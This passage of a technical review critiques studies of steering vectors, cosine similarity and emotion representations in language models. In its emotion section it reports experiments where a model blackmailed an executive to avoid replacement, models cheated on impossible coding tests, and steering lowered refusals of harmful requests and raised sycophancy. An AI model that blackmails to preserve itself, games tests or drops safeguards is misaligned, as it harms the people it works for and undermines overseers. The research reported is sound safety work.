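A second case looks similar but is much weaker. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the researchers added hints toward a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, and then steered models toward mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. They computed two of their four kinds of vector as differences in means and trained the other two by gradient descent. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, all four raised the share of Gemma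 3 12B's answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the vectors trained by gradient descent had cosines of at most 0.04 with the differences in means.

The orthogonal vectors and the large effects come from different question sets. On GPQA, the standard difference in means raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9 points. The MMLU result is puzzling because the gain stayed between 26 and 28 points when the steering strength tripled from 2.5 to 7.5. The gain also depended heavily on the question set used for testing and hardly at all on the one used to build the vector.

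An effect that doesn't depend on the steering vector's direction, origin or strength might come from something common to all the steered runs. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the paper's overview of its experiments doesn't list such a test. The steering may also have been extremely weak. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured in Gemma 3 12B imply that activations differ between texts by thousands of units, though not necessarily at the layers that were steered.

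### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general claim, that infinitely many different vectors have the same effect, so behaviour cannot reveal which one represents a concept. Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the change in each output score per small change in each entry of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has $J v_0 = 0$, then

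$$J(v + v_0) = J v,$$

and adding $v_0$ to a steering vector changes nothing, at least for small pushes.

The argument depends on whether there is a nonzero $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$. $J$ has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per activation entry, and in current models the vocabulary is many times larger than the width. Such a vector is guaranteed only when a matrix has fewer rows than columns, so $J$ can have full rank, in which case only the zero vector has no effect. $J$ also changes with the text, so the same $v_0$ would need to satisfy $Jv_0 = 0$ for every prompt.

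Venkatesh and Kurapath concede in an appendix that the rank can equal the width. They argue that the effective rank is much lower, 57 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they measured these ranks on the covariance of activations from 200 prompts instead of on $J$. A covariance matrix from 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's directions would have looked empty regardless of how the model used them. A push along a direction may have a large effect even if ordinary activations hardly vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two matrices. They also misstate the percentages of empty directions as 94% and 86%, which matches dividing the ranks by 1,000 instead of by the widths.

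Their main experiment has a simpler problem. They computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each, and compared the resulting texts. If the steering vector has length $L$, the cosine between the original and the perturbed vector is

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + 1}},$$

which is 0.995 for a length of 10 and 0.95 for a length of 3. The paper doesn't give the lengths. Louapre's measurements in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that typical activations near the same layer are about 16 long, and that pushes below 5 did almost nothing even in a meaningful direction. A random push of length 1 would probably have gone unnoticed with or without a null space.

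The reported differences are about as large as chance would produce. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured them as Cohen's $d$, the gap between average scores in standard deviations, and treated anything below 0.2 as equivalent. The average size of $d$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 prompts per condition and independent scores, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance.

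In another experiment that varied the prompts' topic and genre, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But $d$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so greater variance lowers $d$ for the same gap.

An appendix contains a better test, in which the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. Adding it moved the output scores 54% to 105% as far as steering had, though it should hardly have changed them if most directions were invisible. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that it moved them less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did, with a ratio between 0.47 and 0.73. Geometry alone predicts about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ moves the steered activations by $L$, while replacing the steering vector with a random one moves them by about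 $\sqrt{2}\,L$.

The most quoted part of the paper compares two methods of extracting a steering vector for each trait, the difference in means and the leading principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores of the steered texts differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −0.54 could just as well have been 0.54. More importantly, the paper does not report whether the principal components changed the scores compared with no steering. Two vectors with no effect would also produce equal scores. A principal component normally has length 1, so without rescaling its effect would have been very weak.

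The experiments therefore do not establish the general claim, though a weaker version is almost certainly true. Models respond much more to some directions than to others, and one behavioural score can't identify a vector. For example, the pushes $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ have the same effect on a computation that uses $(1, 1)$ but opposite effects on one that uses $(1, -1)$. Measuring side effects, activations at later layers and effects on other tasks can help tell such vectors apart.

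### Alignment without an effect

The study of reasoning faithfulness also found vectors that point in similar directions but have little or no effect when used for steering. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors for the Stanford hint from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering with them had almost no effect on two of the three sets. Only one pair of these vectors came from the same layer (layer 9), and its cosine was 0.46. In Gemma 3 4B, two vectors from neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.92, partly because they shared some of their texts, and steering with them had no effect.

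These vectors are consistent with the idea that similar vectors have similar effects, because none of them has any effect. But they show that similarity between vectors is not evidence that the model uses the direction they share. The vectors can align just because texts that mention a hint differ from texts that don't in much the same way across question sets.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how adding an instruction to express a concept changed each prompt's activation, for 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They then steered all the prompts for a concept with the same vector and noted the strength at which the concept first appeared for each prompt. In the main test, on Gemma, prompts with more similar changes, measured by cosine, did not need more similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034,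 indistinguishable from zero.

This is compatible with the finding by Braun and colleagues that steering works better for behaviours whose training differences agree. They compared whole behaviours, and an average can be predictable even when the response to a single prompt is not. Gao and colleagues attribute the unpredictability to overlap among concepts. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more than $d$ concepts, many different mixtures of them can produce the same difference vector. Two prompts with the same difference vector may therefore need different steering.

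They also tested the part of the steering vector at right angles to the change the prompt itself produces. Shrinking this part delayed the concept's appearance, but the text stayed coherent up to higher steering strengths. This part therefore had a substantial effect on the output, which is further reason to doubt that most directions have no effect on a model.

### One direction with several effects

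Two vectors with a cosine of exactly 1 can have different effects if their lengths or contexts differ. Context mattered for a vector that Wang and colleagues trained to make Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. They always applied the same vector at the last token, yet the model made the right choice almost every time on new prompts of the same kind. When they restored the last token's original queries, which determine the earlier tokens it attends to, the trigger stopped working. The vector therefore seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so its effect depends on the preceding text.

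Hewitt used gradient descent to train one direction that steers toward four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, with each length steering toward only one of them. A vector's length can therefore change which behaviour it produces, not just how strong that behaviour is. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task, so adding vectors does not always combine their concepts.

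The obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. An optimiser with thousands of free parameters can probably satisfy four demands at once, whereas nobody designs a difference in means to do anything strange. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call differences in means or sparse-autoencoder directions more natural. He argues that an average of activations is an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples.

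Such a definition could depend on whether real texts move the model's activations as far along the vector as steering does. A researcher could project activations from ordinary text onto Hewitt's direction and check whether any lie as far along it as the four pushes. If they do, and the model responds to those positions as four different things, the direction carries no single concept even in normal operation. If they don't, the result concerns activations that the model never produces without steering.

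That would cover only gentle steering. Adding a difference-in-means vector once, at its original length, moves the average activation for texts without the concept to the average for texts with it. Researchers often add several times that length, where they have no more reason than Hewitt to expect a linear response. His experiments show that nonlinear responses can occur, but not how common they are among vectors computed from texts. Two concept vectors with similar effects at one strength may therefore have different effects at another.

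### Function vectors and format

When a prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small", a model has to work out the relation and apply it to a new word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the parts of the model that drive this behaviour are the same parts that represent the relation in the same way across formats. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, causes and past tenses, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

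To find the attention heads that drive performance on the task, they scrambled the examples to hide the relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The summed output of the few heads that raised it most is a function vector. They also looked for heads that responded similarly to prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They call the summed output of those heads a concept vector, but "invariant vector" is a less confusing name, since a function vector also represents a concept.

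Of their 20 highest-ranked heads, the two searches shared only one in Llama 3.1 8B and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, whatever the relation. Sorting function vectors by cosine would therefore have grouped them by format, not by relation.

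A shared offset may explain part of this, because the vectors are sums of head outputs rather than differences between two sets of texts. Subtracting each format's average might bring vectors for the same relation closer together. But the format also affected how the vectors steered the model. One test prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and then gave the word "salty". The table shows the largest rise in probability for any next token after steering Llama 3.1 70B toward antonyms.

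| Format used to compute the vector | Function vector | Invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple choice pushed the model to start an answer like "(a)" instead of naming the antonym. This result comes from one prompt in a large model, and in the smaller models the pull toward French was negligible. Across all the tests, the invariant vectors were more consistent between formats but had weaker effects when the formats matched. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but can't start one.

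No single vector for "antonym" therefore meets every criterion. The invariant vector identifies the relation better across formats, and the function vector makes the model apply it. If a researcher computes one vector from consistent representations and another from causal effects, a low cosine similarity between them may be correct, even though both can be labeled "antonym".

Sparse autoencoders show a similar gap between how a vector steers and how it is described. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* built steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four methods at five layers, and broke each vector into dictionary entries. The entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The vectors may still contain their concepts, since the entries' labels are often poor and a sparse autoencoder learns from whole activations rather than the differences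 between them. But a vector's name and its success at steering are not enough to predict which entries it breaks into.

### Curved representations

Some concepts have many values instead of two opposite ones. Years form a line and months form a circle, and a model may represent them along a curve that bends through several dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out what cosine similarity means in that case.

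They assume that each value has its own direction, a vector of length 1, and that nearby values have nearby directions. They also assume that for values a small distance $t$ apart, such as neighbouring years, the cosine depends only on that distance:

$$\cos \approx 1 - k\,t^2,$$

for some positive constant $k$. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1 - \cos)$, so the distance between the two directions is about $\sqrt{2k}\;t$. Adding up many small steps then gives

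$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{2k} \times \text{distance between the values}.$$

Cosine similarity therefore tracks how far apart two values of the concept are only when those values are close. Comparing distant values requires measuring along the curve, because the straight line between them cuts across its bends.

They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances did not match the calendar, because recent years were further apart than early ones. The fit became nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.99, when they used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They tried the logarithm only after the plain scale failed, so the order is better evidence than the exact spacing.

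Modell and colleagues studied the dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns whole texts into vectors. Distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar, while plain cosine similarity stopped tracking the calendar for dates far apart. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but their distances fitted less well. In both cases, the researchers first had to reduce the embeddings to a few main directions, and the directions they dropped also contained structure.

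Curvature also produces low cosines between vectors for the same concept. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, the step from January to February and the step from July to August have a cosine of −1, although both mean "one month later". The twelve steps add up to zero, so a difference in means for "one month later" would be zero even if the model represents the order of the months perfectly. A curve for fear or honesty would be harder to recognise, because nobody knows the correct distances between degrees of fear or honesty.

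### What one can infer from a cosine

Despite these counterexamples, the pattern of cosines among concepts is not arbitrary, since it agrees closely across Scherbakov and colleagues' three models. An inert component in one vector can distort a single cosine, but it affects a pattern involving hundreds of other vectors much less. Inferences from the whole pattern are therefore safer than inferences from a single cosine, although shared texts can still produce part of the pattern.

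A high cosine between two vectors from the same layer is evidence that their contrasts moved the activations in similar ways, provided it is well above the baseline for unrelated concepts built with the same recipe. It is reasonable to expect similar steering effects if the part the vectors share is also the part that steers. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ fail this condition if only the second coordinate steers. Steering with the difference between two vectors shows whether that difference matters.

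A low cosine supports a much weaker conclusion. After ruling out noise, different layers and different recipes, a researcher can conclude only that the contrasts moved the activations in different ways. The vectors may still have the same effect, as those for $3x + 2$ did, or represent different points on one curve. A low cosine is unsurprising when the vectors come from different formats or methods.

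Splitting one vector into two parts can often settle the matter. Take the fear vector from short stories, $u$, and the one from diary entries, $v$, both scaled to length 1 and with a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$v = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,r,$$

where $r$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. The researcher can use $r$ alone as a probe and as a steering vector, at the same side effect as $u$ and on texts from both sources. If $r$ neither detects nor changes anything, the vectors differ only in an inert part. If it makes the model write in the first person, the diary vector contains a confound. If it produces fear as well as $u$ does, the model responds to fear along more than one direction, and neither vector is the whole concept.

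## Emotion concepts in small models as a worked case

Emotions are good concepts for trying all of these methods together. Researchers have computed emotion vectors in models from GPT-2 to large commercial ones, and these vectors can be compared with human ratings collected by psychologists. The ratings usually cover valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, while calm is pleasant and low in arousal.

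### The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large closed model from Anthropic. Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also found the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral texts, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

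The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotion words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the score for "terrified" in the later layers. The logit lens gave fitting words for most emotions, such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for sadness.

Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second axis had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because they expect even simple word embeddings to have a similar structure.

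Steering also changed the model's behaviour. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering toward "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any visibly emotional language in its reasoning.

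Sofroniew and colleagues also computed separate vectors for the emotion of the person speaking and the emotion of the other person in the conversation. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, but the cosines among the 171 emotions followed almost the same pattern in both sets. Two sets of vectors can therefore have similar patterns of cosines and still represent different things, so finding similar patterns in two models does not by itself show that their vectors represent the same things.

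Accuracy well above chance does not prove that a probe tracks the intended concept. One probe, meant to track emotions that a character does not show, picked the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages that scored highest in a large collection of ordinary documents had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

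### Repeating the study on small open models

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) follows this recipe most closely, using 205,200 new stories and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses only nine stories per emotion in Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote its own set of stories and processed both sets, which made it possible to separate the effect of the stories from that of the model.

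Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They started with a public collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions and subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the activations on the emotional texts.

Two studies by Jeong (2026) cover a wider range of small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* steered nine models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* compared 21 emotion categories, including "neutral", across twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

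There are also three forum reports by individual experimenters. One trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B, and another computed the fear vector in GPT-2. The third, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, which LessWrong rejected, steered Gemma 2 2B on tasks with an incentive to cheat.

| Study and models | Contrast | Detection | Steering | Description | Similarity structure | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
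| Sofroniew and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One emotion minus the average of 171 | Responds to implied danger | Blackmail: 22% to 72% or 0% | Logit lens, mostly fitting words | Valence 0.81, arousal 0.66 | Random vectors in the main tests |
| Hollowell: Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Same recipe | Identifies emotions in new stories | Not tested | Logit lens, fitting words for 7–10 of 12 emotions | Valence 0.71–0.78, arousal 0.36–0.58 | Human-written texts |
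| Van der Ben and colleagues: Apertus-8B, Gemma 4 E4B | Stories for one emotion, neutral directions removed | Not tested | Not tested | None | Valence up to 0.83, arousal up to 0.45 | Split-half agreement |
| Sun and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B (also Qwen3) | Emotional minus neutral texts | Ratings of single words: valence 0.71, arousal 0.23 | Refusal: 87% to 60% or 94% | None for the vectors | Fitted axes: valence 0.97, arousal 0.87 | Random vectors matched for side effects |
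| Jeong: nine models | Emotional minus neutral texts | Not tested | Expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons | None | No negative cosines between opposites | Random vectors, centring |
| Jeong: twelve models | One category minus the average of 21 | Not tested | Not tested | None | Cosine patterns correlate at 0.74–0.92 in five families | Different texts for each model |
| Forum report: Gemma 3 1B | Two stories per emotion, centred on 12 emotions | Separate dictionary entries, by definition | Small shifts along the steered axis | None | Axes resemble valence and arousal | New stories, random vectors |
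| Forum report: GPT-2 | Frightening minus calm scenes | Gap of 1.5–1.9 standard deviations | No clear fear effect | None | Not tested | Random vectors, more prompts |
| *Emotion steering moves cheat* (forum report): Gemma 2 2B | Calm minus desperate, confident minus anxious | Not tested for these vectors | Cheating: 26% to 44% or 4% | None | Calm and confident: cosine 0.88 | Random vectors, a reliable judge |

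Detection results and decoded words are evidence of whether a model distinguishes emotions. Cosine similarities and axes of variation are evidence of whether it arranges them by valence and arousal. Only steering can show whether that arrangement affects behaviour.

### Distinguishing emotions

Small models clearly distinguish texts about different emotions, but much of this ability could come from vocabulary. In Hollowell's data, word counts from stories on half the topics were enough to identify the matching emotion, out of 171, in stories on the other topics 88% of the time. Removing emotion names from the counts didn't change this.

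The GPT-2 experimenter tried to avoid the problem by describing situations without emotion words. The scores on ten held-out pairs of scenes differed by 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, which would mean an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 if the scores followed a bell curve. But the frightening scenes, such as a parking garage at midnight, may also have shared unfamiliar settings, so the vector might represent something other than fear.

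The sparse autoencoder report has a more basic problem. Its stated main finding is that features exclusive to each emotion have a cosine of exactly zero with those of every other emotion. If a feature counts as exclusive only when it is active for a single emotion, no two emotions can share one, so the cosine has to be zero. Before the experimenter selected the exclusive features, the emotions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.99 with one another. With two stories per emotion, many of the exclusive features could instead represent a character or setting that appeared in only one story.

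Decoded words help somewhat. Hollowell had a language model judge the top five logit-lens tokens for 12 emotions, and most emotions had at least two related tokens. For "guilty", the base version of Gemma 2 2B gave "blames" and "blamed", but the 9-billion-parameter models gave a programming term and unrelated foreign words. "Calm" failed in all four 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. The logit lens ignores what later layers do, so these failures don't mean the vectors are wrong.

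Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol example is better evidence that a vector represents more than vocabulary, because the prompts differ only in a number. The same test would be easy to run on any of the small models.

### Valence and arousal

The evidence for valence is strong. Valence appears as the main axis of variation in all six of Hollowell's models and at some depth in both of van der Ben and colleagues' models, whichever model wrote the stories. It does not require a large model or training as an assistant.

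Part of this structure is already present in the token embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. When Hollowell computed emotion vectors from these embeddings alone, the vectors' main axis had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.51 with valence, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 two-thirds of the way through the models. The correlation with arousal was only 0.13 to 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. The layers therefore strengthen both correlations, and proportionally they strengthen the one with arousal more.

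Arousal is much less stable, however. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18. Hollowell had found that arousal structure appeared to increase with model size, but in the base models this increase almost disappeared when layer 18 replaced layer 17. In both models, Van der Ben and colleagues got correlations of up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. A weak arousal axis may therefore reflect the stories more than the model.

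Sun and colleagues' correlation of 0.87 for arousal overstates how well their axis captures it. They chose a weighted combination of several axes to match the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion labels, and a flexible fit to 27 numbers can easily produce a high correlation. When they tested the axes on 44,728 words with human ratings, the correlation was still 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Single words lack the context that often determines arousal, so the true quality of the arousal axis is probably somewhere between what the two correlations suggest.

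Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence emerged at very different depths. In Apertus-8B, the main axis had almost no relation to valence in the first half of the model. In Gemma 4 E4B with stories by Apertus, the main axis's correlation with valence peaked at layer 16 and was near zero by layer 18, although the relations among the emotions barely changed. The main axis is the one with the most variance, so another distinction may have accounted for more variance than valence at layer 18. Looking at several axes together, as Sun and colleagues did, would show whether valence was still there.

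Jeong's first study seems to contradict all this. No model produced a negative cosine between opposite emotions, and even "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of 0.32 in the model that separated emotions best. Jeong concludes that the method used on Claude does not carry over to small models, but the choice of baseline is a likelier explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions, whereas Jeong subtracted a neutral-text baseline, so every vector still contains whatever emotional texts have in common. That shared offset can make opposite emotions look similar even in a model with a good valence axis.

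Jeong's second study did subtract the average over all categories. The pattern of cosines was similar in five model families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, which had a correlation of about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, which makes its cosines hard to interpret.

The recipe affected the results more than the choice of model did. When Jeong had the models write their own stories and varied eight details, such as the number of prompts and the token position, the correlation between the results of two versions of the recipe in the same model fell to 0.02–0.03. Lowering only the precision of the stored weights reduced it to 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 in Mistral 7B, perhaps because small numerical differences led the models to write different stories. In the comparison between families,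 every model read the same passages, which may have made the models look more similar.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* reports another example of this sensitivity. The cosine between the "calm" and "confident" vectors was 0.11 when they were computed from 100 handwritten story pairs, but 0.88 when they were computed from 500 pairs written by a language model. The vectors from the model-written stories probably mostly represent pleasantness, so steering with them can't distinguish calm from confidence.

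### Effects on behaviour

Emotion vectors can change the tone of a small model's writing. In Jeong's steering experiments, a separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons. On one prompt in GPT-2, raising the strength of the "calm" vector from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. Steering can therefore work in GPT-2 on at least some prompts, despite the collapse in the fear experiment.

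A classifier can also count broken text as a success. Gemma 3 1B sometimes repeated "contentment", which would probably pass as a positive emotion. Steered at every layer with a strength of 0.05, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B produced text about 125 times as unpredictable, by a standard measure, as at 0.005. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered 25 open models, including small Gemma models, with a vector for pain. As the strength increased, the output went from words such as "lost" and "lonely" to "desperate", and finally to repetition or nonsense. The prompts ended with "I feel:", so the test mainly measured which emotion words the models would produce.

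The sparse autoencoder report did not show that steering changed even the model's tone. Its experimenter measured steering by the cosine between the model's activations and the steered axis, and adding the vector changes that cosine by simple arithmetic. The experimenter also claimed that removing the valence direction revealed a hidden negative bias, because the cosine with that direction rose to 0.73. Completely removing the direction would leave a cosine of zero at that layer, so the 0.73 more likely comes from how the experimenter centred or measured the activations.

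Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence of a behavioural effect in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, and lowering arousal raised it to 93.5%. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect. They also report a larger fall, to 5%, but at a strength where 29% to 71% of arousal-steered outputs were abnormal, depending on the benchmark and direction. Arousal steering also worked in Qwen3-8B, but needed strengths about seven times as large.

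The effect may have little to do with emotion. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering changes the probability of words that begin refusals or agreement, such as "can't" and "Here". Raising arousal lowered the combined probability of refusal words at the start of the answer from 89.6% to 65.4%, close to the change in the refusal rate. They also fixed the scores of 21 such words at their values from the start of the answer. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26%. They conclude that the steering effect collapsed as well, but their figures don't support this. With the scores fixed, lowering arousal slightly still raised refusals from 26% to 44%, compared with a rise from 86.5% to 90% when the scores weren't fixed. The words matter for refusal, but steering may also work in other ways.

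The cheating experiment is much weaker evidence. In the main task, the impossible coding test, Gemma 2 2B took the forbidden shortcut in 26% of 50 unsteered replies. Adding the "calm" and "confident" vectors at a strength of 0.15 raised this to 44%, while subtracting them lowered it to 4%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise of 18 points would occur by chance in about one in twenty such comparisons. An earlier run with different prompts and vectors gave only 28%.

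The effect also changed with the task. When the model could cheat by copying an answer from a file, adding the vectors lowered the cheating rate from 46% to 8%, and subtracting them lowered it to 0%. The vectors fail the reversed-vector control on this task because both directions reduced cheating. On a third task, adding them lowered the rate from 56% to 43%. The measured rate also depended on the judge. In a separate experiment in the same post, two language-model judges gave cheating rates of 80% and 33% for the same unsteered replies on the main task.

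Even the increase on the main task would not reproduce the result from Claude, where steering toward "calm" reduced cheating. The same emotion may therefore affect decisions differently in two models that both have a valence axis. In Claude, steering toward "blissful" made the model prefer the steered activities and steering toward "hostile" made it avoid them, as expected from their valence. But "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain that behaviour. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum report on two open models of 27 and 32 billion parameters, found that positive emotions increased sycophancy, as they had in Claude. Sycophancy is therefore a promising behaviour to test in smaller models with the full set of controls.

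None of this is evidence that a model feels anything. A model needs some representation of fear to predict the next sentence of a ghost story, whether or not it can be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, and they stress that their results do not imply subjective experience.
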